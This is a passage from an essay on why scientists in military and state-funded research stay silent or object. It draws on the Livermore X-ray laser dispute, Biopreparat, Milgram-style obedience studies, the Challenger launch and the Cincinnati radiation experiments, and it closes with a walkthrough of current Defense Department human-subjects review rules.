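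In October 1985 Woodruff resigned as associate director. The laboratory said he wanted to devote himself to research. The journal *Science* had just reported problems with the laser tests, and the Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* quoted him as calling the two events "absolutely unconnected". The article did not mention Teller. Like Rotblat at Los Alamos, Woodruff left his post without publicly giving his main reason.

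Woodruff explained why he had left the post in an April 1987 grievance to the university's president, David Gardner. Staying, he wrote, would have lent his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. By his account, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he then moved, at his own suggestion, to a small division that analysed intelligence on foreign weapons. Batzel later downgraded him to "analyst", an entry-level position, and ordered that he get no assignments that would make him visible. In a memo, a university employee-relations official suggested advising Woodruff to "perfect" his complaint in a way that would make it cumbersome, so that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

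Meanwhile the Energy Department had asked two physicists to investigate. One was president of Sandia, which was also one of the department's weapons laboratories, and the other had directed Livermore in the 1960s. They found Teller and Wood optimistic but judged that both had been giving personal views. The officials who had received those views said they did not feel misled. The Sandia president thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

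The grievance had been with the university for six months when a scientists' group largely opposed to SDI released it to the press in October 1987. Woodruff confirmed that it was genuine and called its release "totally inappropriate". But publicity got him further than the internal procedure had. Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate, and the university promised Woodruff a job of "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. In December he became head of Livermore's treaty verification programme and told reporters he was happy with the post, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Critic of ‘Star Wars’ Optimism Gets Lead in Treaty Verification* (1987). He had evidently kept his clearance, which made this recovery possible.

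### What GAO found

GAO disagreed with Woodruff on an important point, finding that the laboratory's official statements, including some of his own, resembled most of the Teller and Wood statements he objected to. In a memorandum of January 1984, three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff described two of the three measurements as "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". He used "qualitative" only for the third, though he added that it was still unknown whether a weapon was feasible. Official plans also broadly supported Teller's date for the original Excalibur, but they were based on budgets that never came. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed on whether the disputed statements were accurate.

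These findings make it harder to see the dispute as one between a sober manager and a reckless promoter. But GAO could not settle who was right about the laser, because it used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not check whether they were true. It did not search the official records for anything like the desk-sized weapon, and Batzel had told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim. It found no official date for Super-Excalibur to match Teller's. Official statements began mentioning Super-Excalibur's brightness shortly after Teller's letters, so he may have influenced the statements GAO compared him with. Two years earlier, GAO (1986) had called the X-ray laser a research programme with many unresolved issues, which is closer to Woodruff's view than to Teller's.

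If all the scientists in a laboratory have reason to be hopeful about a programme because it brings in money, comparing one scientist's views with the others' will not reveal their shared optimism. The university's senior vice president told the professors' committee that the laboratories were "inherently not going to give a balanced view".

GAO did not examine Woodruff's grievance either, so it reached no conclusion on whether Batzel had retaliated. The university, Woodruff's employer, was handling the grievance. This arrangement also worked against two former Livermore employees who claimed, two decades later, that they had lost their jobs for raising safety concerns. The state's supreme court dismissed their lawsuit because the university had already considered their retaliation complaint, as Physics Today's *State supreme court dismisses LLNL whisteblower lawsuit* (2008) reported. One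 justice, in a passage reproduced by the watchdog group POGO, called the protection for whistleblowers "illusory" if the organisation that tried to silence an employee also judges the claim.

After GAO's report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore and said, "I put my money on Dr. Teller," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He wanted such disputes "fought out inside the lab". Woodruff told the paper that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him, and he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable. In July 1988, Teller took Wood to the White House to present their next anti-missile idea to Reagan and Vice President Bush, according to Heppenheimer's *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab*.

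According to Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, five of the eight scientists interviewed complained in January 1989 that GAO's report had misrepresented them. Hardman's essay is hostile to the laboratory and muddles some of the chronology, so this claim needs caution, but The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* confirms that a congressman asked GAO to retract the report. GAO refused, saying that some of the scientists might have changed their minds but that it had accurately reported what they said at the time.

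Hardman writes that Woodruff eventually took a job at Los Alamos. There he worked for the same university, at a laboratory with the same sponsor.

### Biopreparat

Woodruff's position improved once Congress and the newspapers knew about his complaint. A Soviet scientist could not appeal to a free press, an independent court or an opposition legislator. Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, was officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. It also secretly developed biological weapons for the Defence Ministry, although the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty that banned them.

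Biopreparat did some real civilian work, which made its cover story convincing. Cleared staff heard a different justification. Ken Alibek, later its first deputy director, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that when he joined, a KGB officer told him about the treaty banning biological weapons and said the Americans were secretly breaking it. Alibek believed him. Staff had better pay and conditions than most Soviet scientists, and KGB officers in the institutes watched them. Anyone who objected risked losing those privileges and had no rival employer to move to, because the state ran every laboratory.

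Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989. His information led Britain and the United States to press the Soviet leadership, which let Western inspectors into several sites in January 1991. Alibek visited American facilities that December and concluded that the United States had no such programme. He resigned and moved there in 1992. Neither man could safely tell the world about the programme, or find an audience for what he knew, until he left the Soviet Union.

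Defectors need the goodwill of the governments that take them in. Alibek later worked in American biodefence, where a more frightening Soviet programme meant more demand for his expertise. Other specialists have doubted some of his claims, especially about attempts to combine smallpox with Ebola. Nobody can easily check what either man privately thought while he was still running laboratories. There is much stronger evidence that a large illegal programme existed. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, and in 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues traced the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk to a release from a military site there.

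### How funding shapes what scientists say

Most scientists with military funding never face a KGB officer or a director who blocks their letters. The money's influence on them is harder to see because they can take it willingly and still choose their own projects.

American psychology after 1945 is one example. Federal law all but barred the new National Science Foundation from funding most social research until 1954, so researchers turned to the armed services. An essay published by the Stimson Center reports that the Office of Naval Research spent more than $17 million on psychology at over 120 universities in its first decade. The American Psychological Association gave the Office a certificate of appreciation. John Darley, a psychologist whose laboratory received Navy money, admitted in 1952 that such contracts steered scholars towards subjects the military cared about, and that scholars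 found the money too tempting to refuse.

The historian Paul Edwards, whom the essay cites, calls this relationship "mutual orientation". The military office sets out a broad problem, and researchers describe their interests to fit it, sometimes only pretending to care about the military use. The researchers may feel quite free, but over many grants the subjects that attract money grow while others shrink. In the study of international relations, for example, research on how to wage or threaten war became dominant, and research on peace and cooperation became marginal.

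Researchers in a field that depends on its sponsor may stop asking some questions without noticing. In 1964 the U.S. Army funded Project Camelot, a multi-million-dollar study of the causes of revolution in Latin America. Its designers thought they were building theory and preventing violence. Scholars and officials abroad were outraged when they learned of it in June 1965. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung pointed out that the project assumed the American military was a force for good. American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic that April to stop a movement to restore an elected president.

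Naomi Oreskes makes a similar case about oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021). With Navy funding, oceanographers learned a great deal about what mattered to submarines, such as how sound travels through water, but much less about the ocean as a habitat. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found that weapons scientists at Livermore held a range of political views, including liberal ones. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he describes them as largely convinced that their work helped to prevent war, and a sponsor does not need to silence people who sincerely agree with it.

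Among microbiologists, some of the pressure not to object came from colleagues. Vogel studied the American biological weapons programme at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which ran until 1969. Prominent civilian microbiologists had organised the programme during the Second World War, and they went on advising the military afterwards and disciplined dissenters within their own profession. A young researcher who criticised Detrick therefore risked offending people with influence far beyond the Army.

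These studies show which subjects grew and who led the profession, but they are weaker evidence about individuals. A scientist who took military money and never complained may have been afraid or may have agreed with the work. Funding can also attract people who already share the sponsor's aims.

### Advisers with secure university posts

If dependence on the sponsor keeps people quiet, those who depend on it less should speak more freely, and some did. David Parnas, a university computer scientist, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 and published his reasons. That same year, Woodruff left his post but kept quiet about Teller. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who had advised Eisenhower and Kennedy, broke with the government over Vietnam. Hamblin writes that Wiesner, as president of MIT, later sympathised with efforts to separate the university from its military laboratory.

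Advisers could also change policy without resigning. Meselson, a Harvard professor, learned about the American biological weapons programme in 1963 while consulting for the government's arms control agency. He spent the next several years arguing against it, including to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who became President Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Military doubts about the weapons' usefulness made the decision easier, but Vogel also credits scientific critics with helping to end the research at Detrick.

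Some advisers stayed quiet even though their salaries were secure. Sarah Bridger, whose book Hamblin reviews, describes Nixon's science advisers Lee DuBridge and Edward David as "milquetoast". Neither commented on Vietnam or disagreed with the president on any substantive policy. DuBridge was already well established, having run the California Institute of Technology for more than twenty years before he took the job. But whatever an adviser's standing, the president can still stop listening to one who quarrels with him.

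## Why participants come to accept what they see

Secrecy and dependence on a sponsor do not fully explain why people stay silent about wrongdoing. Carl Elliott, a philosopher who teaches medical ethics at the University of Minnesota, writes in The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* that bystanders usually say nobody would have listened or that they feared retribution. But he points out that many bystanders in medical research are tenured professors. They also stay silent, even though universities cannot easily fire them.

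Psychologists have tested whether people comply with requests they could refuse with almost no penalty. In the best-known experiments, most people complied, though researchers still disagree about why.

### Milgram's shock experiment

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), the psychologist Stanley Milgram described an experiment at Yale University in which he told 40 men from the New Haven area that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each man received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened. A rigged draw made him the "teacher" and an accomplice of Milgram's the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a fake shock generator. Its 30 switches were marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that went up to "Danger: Severe Shock" and beyond.

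At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

All 40 men went to 300 volts. Fourteen stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26, or 65 percent, went to the end. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that 1.2 percent would. The experimenter could not punish anyone who refused. Many of the men sweated, trembled or laughed nervously, and some called the experiment senseless but carried on.

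### Later versions

Ethical rules now prevent psychologists from repeating Milgram's whole procedure. Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University repeated part of it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), using a version in which the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts. Most of Milgram's participants who continued past that point had gone on to the highest voltage, so Burger ended the session as soon as people showed whether they would continue. He also screened out volunteers whom the experience might distress. Of 40 people, 28 (70 percent) were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

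Another 30 people watched an accomplice refuse to go on and then took over the accomplice's role, and 19 of them were still ready to continue. Milgram had found much larger effects when he added dissenters. Elliott reports that no participants continued when a second experimenter objected to the shocks, and that people were also much readier to stop when two fellow participants refused. A single dissenting peer may have less influence than a dissenting superior, though the experiments differ too much to settle this. If rank does matter, Roy Woodruff's colleagues at Livermore lost the influence of a dissenting superior when he resigned so quietly.

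Obedience rates vary between experiments. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?*, Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues found higher obedience in 2015 than Milgram had, but they used weaker shocks. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make fifteen increasingly hostile comments to someone who was failing a test, and only 30 percent obeyed throughout.

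### An experiment with a way to report

Milgram's participants could only continue or stop. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) added the option of reporting the experimenter, which makes it the closest of these studies to an insider's situation.

A stern, formally dressed experimenter at the VU University in Amsterdam asked each of 149 students for the names of some fellow students. He then described an experiment in Rome that had cut six people off from all sight and sound. All six had panicked, and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data. He said he wanted to repeat the experiment on students, whose brains might be more sensitive. He asked each participant to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to include at least two of the words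 "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and could not mention the harmful effects.

He left the student alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven minutes in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. He had explained that the committee was still deciding whether to approve the study. A student could report the study anonymously by ticking a box on a form and putting it in the mailbox. The researchers described this set-up in full to 138 other students and asked what they, and the average student at their university, would do.

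| | Wrote the message | Refused | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 other students predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What those 138 predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

Fear of retaliation cannot explain this result, because the form was anonymous and saying no carried no penalty. The researchers also found no differences among the three groups on personality tests, but they could easily have missed a real one because only 14 people reported.

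Of the 14 who reported, nine had also written the message, so like J. J. Nickson in the plutonium case, they both collaborated and objected. The 21 who refused but reported nothing chose exit without voice, in Hirschman's terms. The experimenter noticed that most of them had made up their minds in the first room and then took little interest in anything around them, including the forms. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest it may not have occurred to them to do more than refuse.

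Some students may have had a better reason for not reporting. They knew that a committee was already examining the study, and they may have thought that protecting students was its job. Real insiders can reason the same way about an ethics committee or an inspector general. This reasoning is sensible if the committee knows the facts, but in this case the experimenter was using the students' messages to influence the committee.

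The gap between prediction and behaviour also matters when people judge the past. Someone who reads about an abusive programme and feels sure they would have objected is making the same kind of prediction as the 138 students, nearly all of whom expected to refuse or report.

### Obedience or belief in the work

In his 1963 paper, Milgram offered several explanations: participants trusted Yale, thought the research had a worthy purpose, felt they had promised to help, and had nobody to discuss it with. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes how, roughly a decade later, he settled on the "agentic state", in which a person facing an authority stops feeling responsible and becomes an instrument of someone else's wishes.

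Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, reject this. They argue that the participants continued because they identified with the scientific goal and with the experimenter who represented it. On this view, which they call engaged followership, people knowingly do harm because they think it serves something good. They remain responsible for the harm and may put effort and imagination into it.

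Part of the evidence comes from the experimenter's four phrases. The second, "The experiment requires that you continue", appeals to the science, and the fourth is a direct order. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, point out that participants refused nearly every time they heard the order, and every time in Burger's replication. Anyone who heard it had already resisted three times, so this alone proves little. But when another experiment gave different phrases to different people, the order again worked least well, which is hard to explain if people obey blindly.

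The other evidence is more mixed. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues asked 198 postgraduates to choose insulting words for 30 pictured groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. Those who thought they were helping neuroscience completed 22.8 pictures on average, compared with 18.1 for those who thought they were helping social science. A second study found a similar effect, but a third did not. The researchers suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, which is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They also cite an analysis of interviews with 46 of Milgram's participants, only 11 of whom said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important.

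Some of Milgram's results fit both accounts. Full obedience fell to 48 percent when he moved the experiment from Yale to a commercial building. Participants there may have cared less about the science, or they may have seen the experimenter as less of an authority.

Archival research has weakened the original claim too. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) reviews evidence that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance, and that interviewers pressed participants to explain their actions as obedience. Many participants also doubted that the shocks were real, although Milgram had written that nearly all were convinced. If many did doubt it, the 65 percent figure overstates how many were willing to hurt someone. The experiments still show that a respectable institution can get people to do things they find distressing, but not that most people will do anything an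 authority orders.

The Stanford Prison Experiment has a similar problem. Philip Zimbardo, who led it and later co-authored the Amsterdam study, assigned students to act as guards or prisoners in a mock jail. He stopped the experiment after six days because the guards had become abusive. He and his colleagues published the results in a journal of the Office of Naval Research and attributed the cruelty to the role of guard. But Zimbardo had told the guards beforehand that they could create fear and a sense of powerlessness. When Haslam and Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC without such a briefing, the participants did not automatically conform to their roles.

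### Which account fits military research

Engaged followership describes scientists in military research better than obedience does. Designing a weapon takes imagination, unlike pressing a switch, and nobody can do it well just by following orders. Most of the Livermore scientists whom Hugh Gusterson studied believed in their work. Woodruff withheld his letters about the X-ray laser without being directly ordered to, though he may have been thinking of his career as well as the laboratory.

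Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is better evidence. When he left, the same people were in charge and the project was as prestigious as ever, but the threat of a German bomb had gone. If obedience had been keeping him there, the end of that threat should have made no difference.

Most of his colleagues knew much of what he knew and stayed. Haslam and Reicher could answer that the scientists identified with the project itself by then, which would fit Richard Feynman's account of the rush. But that answer makes their theory harder to test, because almost any reason for staying can count as identification with something.

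Obedience probably explains more about soldiers and junior technicians, who receive direct orders and can suffer for refusing them. Motives can differ even within one programme. The Public Health Service ran the Tuskegee syphilis study, and John Heller, who had directed its venereal disease division, recalled of the doctors and civil servants that "some merely followed orders, others worked for the glory of science", according to Birney and colleagues.

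### Normalisation of deviance and the Challenger launch

Milgram's participants knew within minutes that something was wrong, but people in a long programme may never have a moment when they realise it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book studies the American space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA, the civilian space agency, sponsored the programme, and a contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the booster rockets.

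Each booster consisted of segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas inside. According to the design, the gas should not have damaged the rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. Vaughan describes what they did next as a sequence that recurred over the following years:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
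2. They formally acknowledged that the risk might be greater than they had thought.
3. They investigated and ran tests, which indicated that the ring would still seal with more erosion than they had found, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed.
4. Thiokol and NASA officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew and came back safely.

The safe return then became evidence for accepting the next sign of danger. Engineers now compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, instead of with a design that allowed none. After a cold-weather launch in January 1985, they found that gas had blown past a primary ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through one primary ring and eroded the ring behind it. The shuttle kept flying. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People who work with a departure from the standard every day stop seeing it as one, although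 an outsider would notice it immediately.

The evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters predicted unusual cold, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged their data. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Vaughan argues that the managers broke no rules. NASA expected objections to rest on numbers, and the engineers had only patchy data on temperature. Their company had also repeatedly certified the joint that worried them as an acceptable risk.

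The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on commercial dependence. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself at NASA's urging, and against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Normalisation was also incomplete. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers in writing six months earlier that the joint could cost lives. Vaughan's account is most convincing about the years of routine reviews before the accident. On the evening before the accident, several people saw the danger and said so, but their managers overruled them.

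Something similar may have happened in medicine. A doctor who had often given patients harmless tracer doses without telling them would have had little reason to single out the missing consent when a colleague did something more dangerous. The O-rings, however, left physical damage that engineers had to examine after every flight, and the last failure was on live television. A patient who never learns of an experiment leaves no such evidence, so a bad practice in medical research can continue much longer.

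### Moral disengagement

People who recognise a wrong may still find ways to avoid feeling guilty about it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement, meaning that people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to a particular act.

Participants may use a euphemism for what they are doing. When a Los Alamos scientist referred to "the 49 experiment", using the code for plutonium protected a secret, but it also meant the scientist didn't have to name what doctors were putting into a patient.

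Divided responsibility has a similar effect. If one person orders the material, another injects it, a third measures the results and a fourth stamps the report secret, each can think the important decision was someone else's. Compartmentalisation divides work this way for security reasons. Bandura and two colleagues tested the idea in 1975 by asking students to set the strength of electric shocks. The students chose stronger shocks when they believed the final level would be the average of several people's choices. They also chose much stronger ones after overhearing someone describe the recipients as less than human. In Amsterdam, students who had written the message gave reasons such as "It was expected of me, that's why I continued". However, they gave these reasons afterwards and may have been excusing a decision they had made for other reasons.

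Pointing to a worse enemy makes an act look mild or necessary. The KGB's story about a secret American weapons programme gave Ken Alibek this kind of justification.

An appeal to a worse enemy can also be a good argument, as it was in the case of Nazi Germany. Bandura's theory gives no way to tell from the words alone whether someone is reasoning or rationalising. What the person does when the facts change can help distinguish the two. Rotblat and Alibek both reconsidered their work when the threat that had justified it disappeared.

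### Colleagues who saw nothing wrong

People who morally disengage are quieting their conscience, so they must first sense that something is wrong. *In Medicine, the Morally Unthinkable Too Easily Comes to Seem Normal* (Elliott, 2024) describes colleagues who never sensed it. Elliott had long assumed that saying no was mainly a matter of courage. After interviewing insiders who had exposed abusive medical research, he concluded that he had overlooked moral perception, because people have to recognise a wrong before they can be brave about it. In Near and Miceli's scheme, these colleagues never get past the first decision, whether the practice is wrong.

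Two of the doctors Elliott describes, Michael Wilkins and William Bronston, started work in the early 1970s at Willowbrook, a New York state institution for mentally disabled children. They found naked children lying in their own urine, and a research unit where doctors deliberately infected children with hepatitis. The Army had helped pay for that research. When Wilkins and Bronston tried to enlist other doctors and nurses to reform the place, they met indifference or hostility. Conditions began to change only after Wilkins went to a reporter. Bronston told Elliott that staff adjusted to Willowbrook because doctors ran it and vouched for it, and because it had hired them to go along.

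Elliott thinks medical training contributes to this acceptance. Students have to get used to cutting up corpses and watching staff restrain patients by force, and they learn to treat their own discomfort as inexperience. He recalls that in 1985 he and other students took turns performing a pelvic examination on an anaesthetised woman. He does not know whether she had consented, and at the time he did as he was told. Training that enables people to do necessary but disturbing work can also stop them noticing when the work is wrong. Military and weapons research presumably has a similar effect, since its staff must get used to thinking calmly about mass death.

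Elliott cites the psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the idea of groupthink and held that the pressure to conform is especially strong in organisations with a deep sense of mission. If the aim is righteous, obstructing it feels wrong. This view is close to Haslam and Reicher's, and it applies to military laboratories at least as well as to hospitals.

Elliott's evidence comes mostly from people who objected, and they may be wrong about what their colleagues saw. A nurse who seemed indifferent may have been frightened, or may have complained earlier and given up. Interviews with those who stayed silent would help, although it would be convenient for them to say they had seen nothing wrong.

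Abuse seems easier to see from a distance. Peter Buxtun, the Public Health Service employee who exposed the Tuskegee study, was not a doctor, did not plan a career in public health, and worked about 2,000 miles from Alabama under supervisors who had no part in the study. Wilkins and Bronston were new to Willowbrook. These are only three people, but if participants come to see abuse as normal, newcomers and staff from other departments should notice more than those who built the programme.

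### From an hour in a laboratory to a career

Psychology experiments may understate how hard it is to object in real life, because participants meet the experimenter only once and have little to lose, while a weapons scientist could lose colleagues, a home and a security clearance. The experiments may also overstate the difficulty, because participants were new to the situation and had little or no time to think. An insider has expertise and, as Elliott points out, usually has months or years to read, ask questions and talk to others.

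Extra time can lead participants either to object to what they see or to accept it. The Chicago scientists organised their objections to bombing Japan once the pressure of work had eased. At NASA and Thiokol, four years of reviews made the damaged O-rings look more acceptable. Time probably helps most when people use it to talk to someone who isn't part of the routine.

The 9 percent reporting rate in the Amsterdam study therefore does not show how many weapons scientists would report an abuse. Miceli and Near's surveys at least cover real workplaces. The experiments are better at showing that people can stay silent without any threat, and that they are bad at predicting what they themselves would do.

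The experimenters had also decided in advance what the wrongdoing was. Insiders have to work that out themselves, often while colleagues they respect disagree, as happened at Livermore over the X-ray laser.

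## Ethics committees in military and state research

An ethics committee takes some of the burden of objecting off individual insiders. Before an experiment on people starts, a panel that is not running it must decide whether it is acceptable, so raising objections is part of a member's job. The term for such a committee in American rules is institutional review board (IRB). The Public Health Service made local review a condition of its research grants in 1966. The next year, a faculty committee at the University of Cincinnati reviewed a study of dying patients that the Defense Department partly funded.

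### The Cincinnati irradiation study

In 1958 Eugene Saenger, a radiologist at the university's medical school, proposed to the Army a study of how whole-body radiation affects human metabolism. The Defense Department funded the work from 1960 to 1971. Military planners wanted a laboratory test that would show how much radiation a soldier had absorbed in a nuclear attack, and they wanted to know how soon irradiated troops would be too ill to fight.

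Saenger's team studied patients with advanced cancer at Cincinnati General Hospital. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments put their number at about 90. Most of the patients were poor, and a majority were Black. They received whole-body radiation in doses from 25 to 300 rads. Doses at the upper end can kill even a healthy person by destroying the bone marrow.

Saenger maintained that the radiation was treatment, meant to shrink tumours and relieve pain, and that the military paid only for the tests around it. Doctors did use whole-body radiation against some blood and lymph cancers, but most of the Cincinnati patients had solid tumours, such as colon, lung or breast cancers, which resist radiation at doses the whole body can survive. The team also told hospital staff not to discuss nausea or vomiting with the patients, because a warning might bring on the symptoms the researchers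 were measuring. This precaution helped the research without benefiting the patients. The team did not use written consent forms until 1965, although the Wilson memorandum had required signed consent for the department's research on atomic warfare since 1953.

In 1967 the faculty committee considered a new phase in which doctors would remove and store some of a patient's bone marrow, irradiate the patient, then return the marrow. The proposal was titled "Protection of Humans with Stored Autologous Marrow" ("autologous" means the patient's own). The title described a way of surviving radiation, which interested the military, and did not mention cancer.

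George Shields, one of the reviewers, withdrew from the subcommittee because he worked closely with the investigators. He still sent confidential comments on 13 March, recommending that the committee reject the study. He wrote that the team's own results indicated that the proposed radiation killed 25 percent of patients, which would mean nine deaths among 36 people. He thought this was too high but conceded that this was only an opinion. He wanted patients told that they had a one-in-four chance of dying from the treatment within a few weeks.

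The investigators revised the proposal, giving it a new title that began "The Therapeutic Effect of Total Body Irradiation" and a new stated aim, to relieve cancer. Another reviewer, Thomas Gaffney, objected. In a memorandum of 17 April he pointed out that the team had already given 150 to 200 rads to some 18 patients and had found considerable illness and no benefit. The new study would have only 16 patients with a variety of cancers, too few and too mixed to show whether the treatment worked. He suspected that the revision was a "subterfuge" for pursuing the original purpose.

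The committee let the study go ahead, although the new title and aim had not answered Gaffney's point that the earlier patients had not benefited. The objections probably failed partly because Shields had stood aside, so the member with the most alarming estimate of the risk did not take part in the decision. The other reviewers were judging their colleagues' work. Calling the study therapy also made the danger look like a risk a doctor may reasonably take with a dying patient, and when a patient did die, the cancer was always a possible cause. The Defense Department, which might have provided a second opinion, wanted the data.

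The study ended after the Washington Post reported on it in October 1971. The American College of Radiology reviewed the work for a senator and defended it. Junior faculty at the university, led by Martha Stephens, who taught English, read the project's reports and concluded that the radiation had probably killed many patients. Like Peter Buxtun at the Public Health Service, Stephens worked outside the department whose work she criticised. In 1973 Saenger's team acknowledged that the treatment might have contributed to eight deaths. The patients' families sued, and the defendants settled in 1999 for about $5.4 million.

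### The rules now in force

Three sets of rules now govern this kind of research, including the Common Rule and the Defense Department's Instruction 3216.02. The Common Rule sets out how ethics boards work at most federal agencies, and the department has adopted it as part 219 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Instruction adds the department's own requirements. The department began calling itself the Department of War in 2025, and its official list, *DoW Instructions*, dates the Instruction to April 2020 and the latest amendment, Change 2, to 25 July 2025.

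The third is a statute, section 980 of title 10 of the United States Code. Govinfo's *§ 980. Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects* shows that the Department of Defense may not spend its appropriations on research with human experimental subjects unless they have given informed consent in advance. A legal representative may consent instead only if the research is meant to benefit the subject. *HRP 132 POLICY DoD* (2025), from the Seattle cancer research centre Fred Hutch, requires both the review board and the investigator to address that benefit. Counsel Stack's *Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects*, a copy of the statute current through Public Law 119-73, still contains the consent requirement.

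The Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement for a particular project only if the project advances a medical product that the armed forces need and could benefit the subject directly, according to LegalFix's *§ 980. Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects*. In practice, the department's Office for Human Research Protections or its delegate makes the decision (Michigan State University, *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A*, revised December 2025).

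### One protocol from proposal to closure

If a university physiologist has an Air Force contract to test whether a new stimulant keeps tired soldiers alert, she submits a protocol describing what she will do, and to whom, to her university's review board. Under the Common Rule, the board must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the university. A member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions but may not otherwise take part in the review. This rule keeps an investigator's friends from approving her work, but it would also have excluded Shields.

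The board can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it (Defense Health Agency, 2023). University officials may block a study the board has approved but may not approve one it has rejected.

The board must check more when the military funds a study. It has to document that it considered the study's scientific merit, so it would have to consider a complaint like Gaffney's about sample size. It also cannot call the stimulant low-risk on the grounds that soldiers face worse on duty. Michigan State University notes that the dangers of a subject's occupation do not count towards the everyday risks that define "minimal risk". The consent form must state that the department is funding the study and that its representatives may read the research records.

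The protocol then goes to a human research protection official (HRPO), a federal employee who reviews it for the sponsor. At the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the laboratory's commander appoints this official. AFRL's *DoW Supported Extramural Research* (2026) lists what the physiologist has to send:

- the signed contract and its statement of work
- everything she gave the university's board
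- the board's approval letter, with its assessment of the risk
- the final consent form and recruitment material

The official reviews each study separately, even if one contract pays for several, and does not start a review until the submission is complete. If the submitter does not respond to a request for missing items within 90 days, the Air Force Research Laboratory withdraws the submission.

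This second review mainly checks that the university followed the rules. The official then issues a letter of concurrence or non-concurrence. The contract clause reprinted in AFRL's *HRPO Information Sheet* forbids the contractor to start the research on people, or spend money on it, until the official has accepted the board's approval. If the physiologist claims that her study is exempt from full review, the official makes the final decision.

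The sponsoring armed service or agency must also review some studies, including those that need a waiver of advance consent, most studies abroad, and those that collect large amounts of genetic data from military personnel. The genetic studies need a security review too, because the department fears that someone could use the data against its people.

Once the study is running, the physiologist needs approval from both the board and the official before she makes a substantial change, such as recruiting a new group of subjects or altering how she obtains consent. She may make a change before it is approved only to remove an immediate hazard. If the board's approval expires, she must stop all research at 11:59 that night, including analysis of data she has collected.

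The university has 30 days to tell the official about risks to subjects, serious breaches of the rules or a suspension by the board. The department's central office must be told about unexpected risks and suspensions within five days. AFRL can also send auditors to interview the staff, watch a consent interview and read the files. A staff interview gives a worried research assistant a chance to raise concerns without having to find out where to complain.

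The university's board can suspend or end its approval of the study if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The department can prohibit research that presents "unacceptable hazards", issue a stop-work order and withhold payment. It may also contact journals that have published articles based on research that broke its rules. When the military support ends, the physiologist can close the study, or remove the department's name from the documents and continue with other funding, overseen only by the university board.

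### How independent the second review is

In the physiologist's case, the university appoints one reviewer and the sponsor appoints the other. That is better than the arrangement at Cincinnati, where only the university reviewed the ethics. Saenger would also find it harder to avoid review by calling his work therapy, because the Instruction exempts medical care only if its sole purpose is to treat or diagnose the patient.

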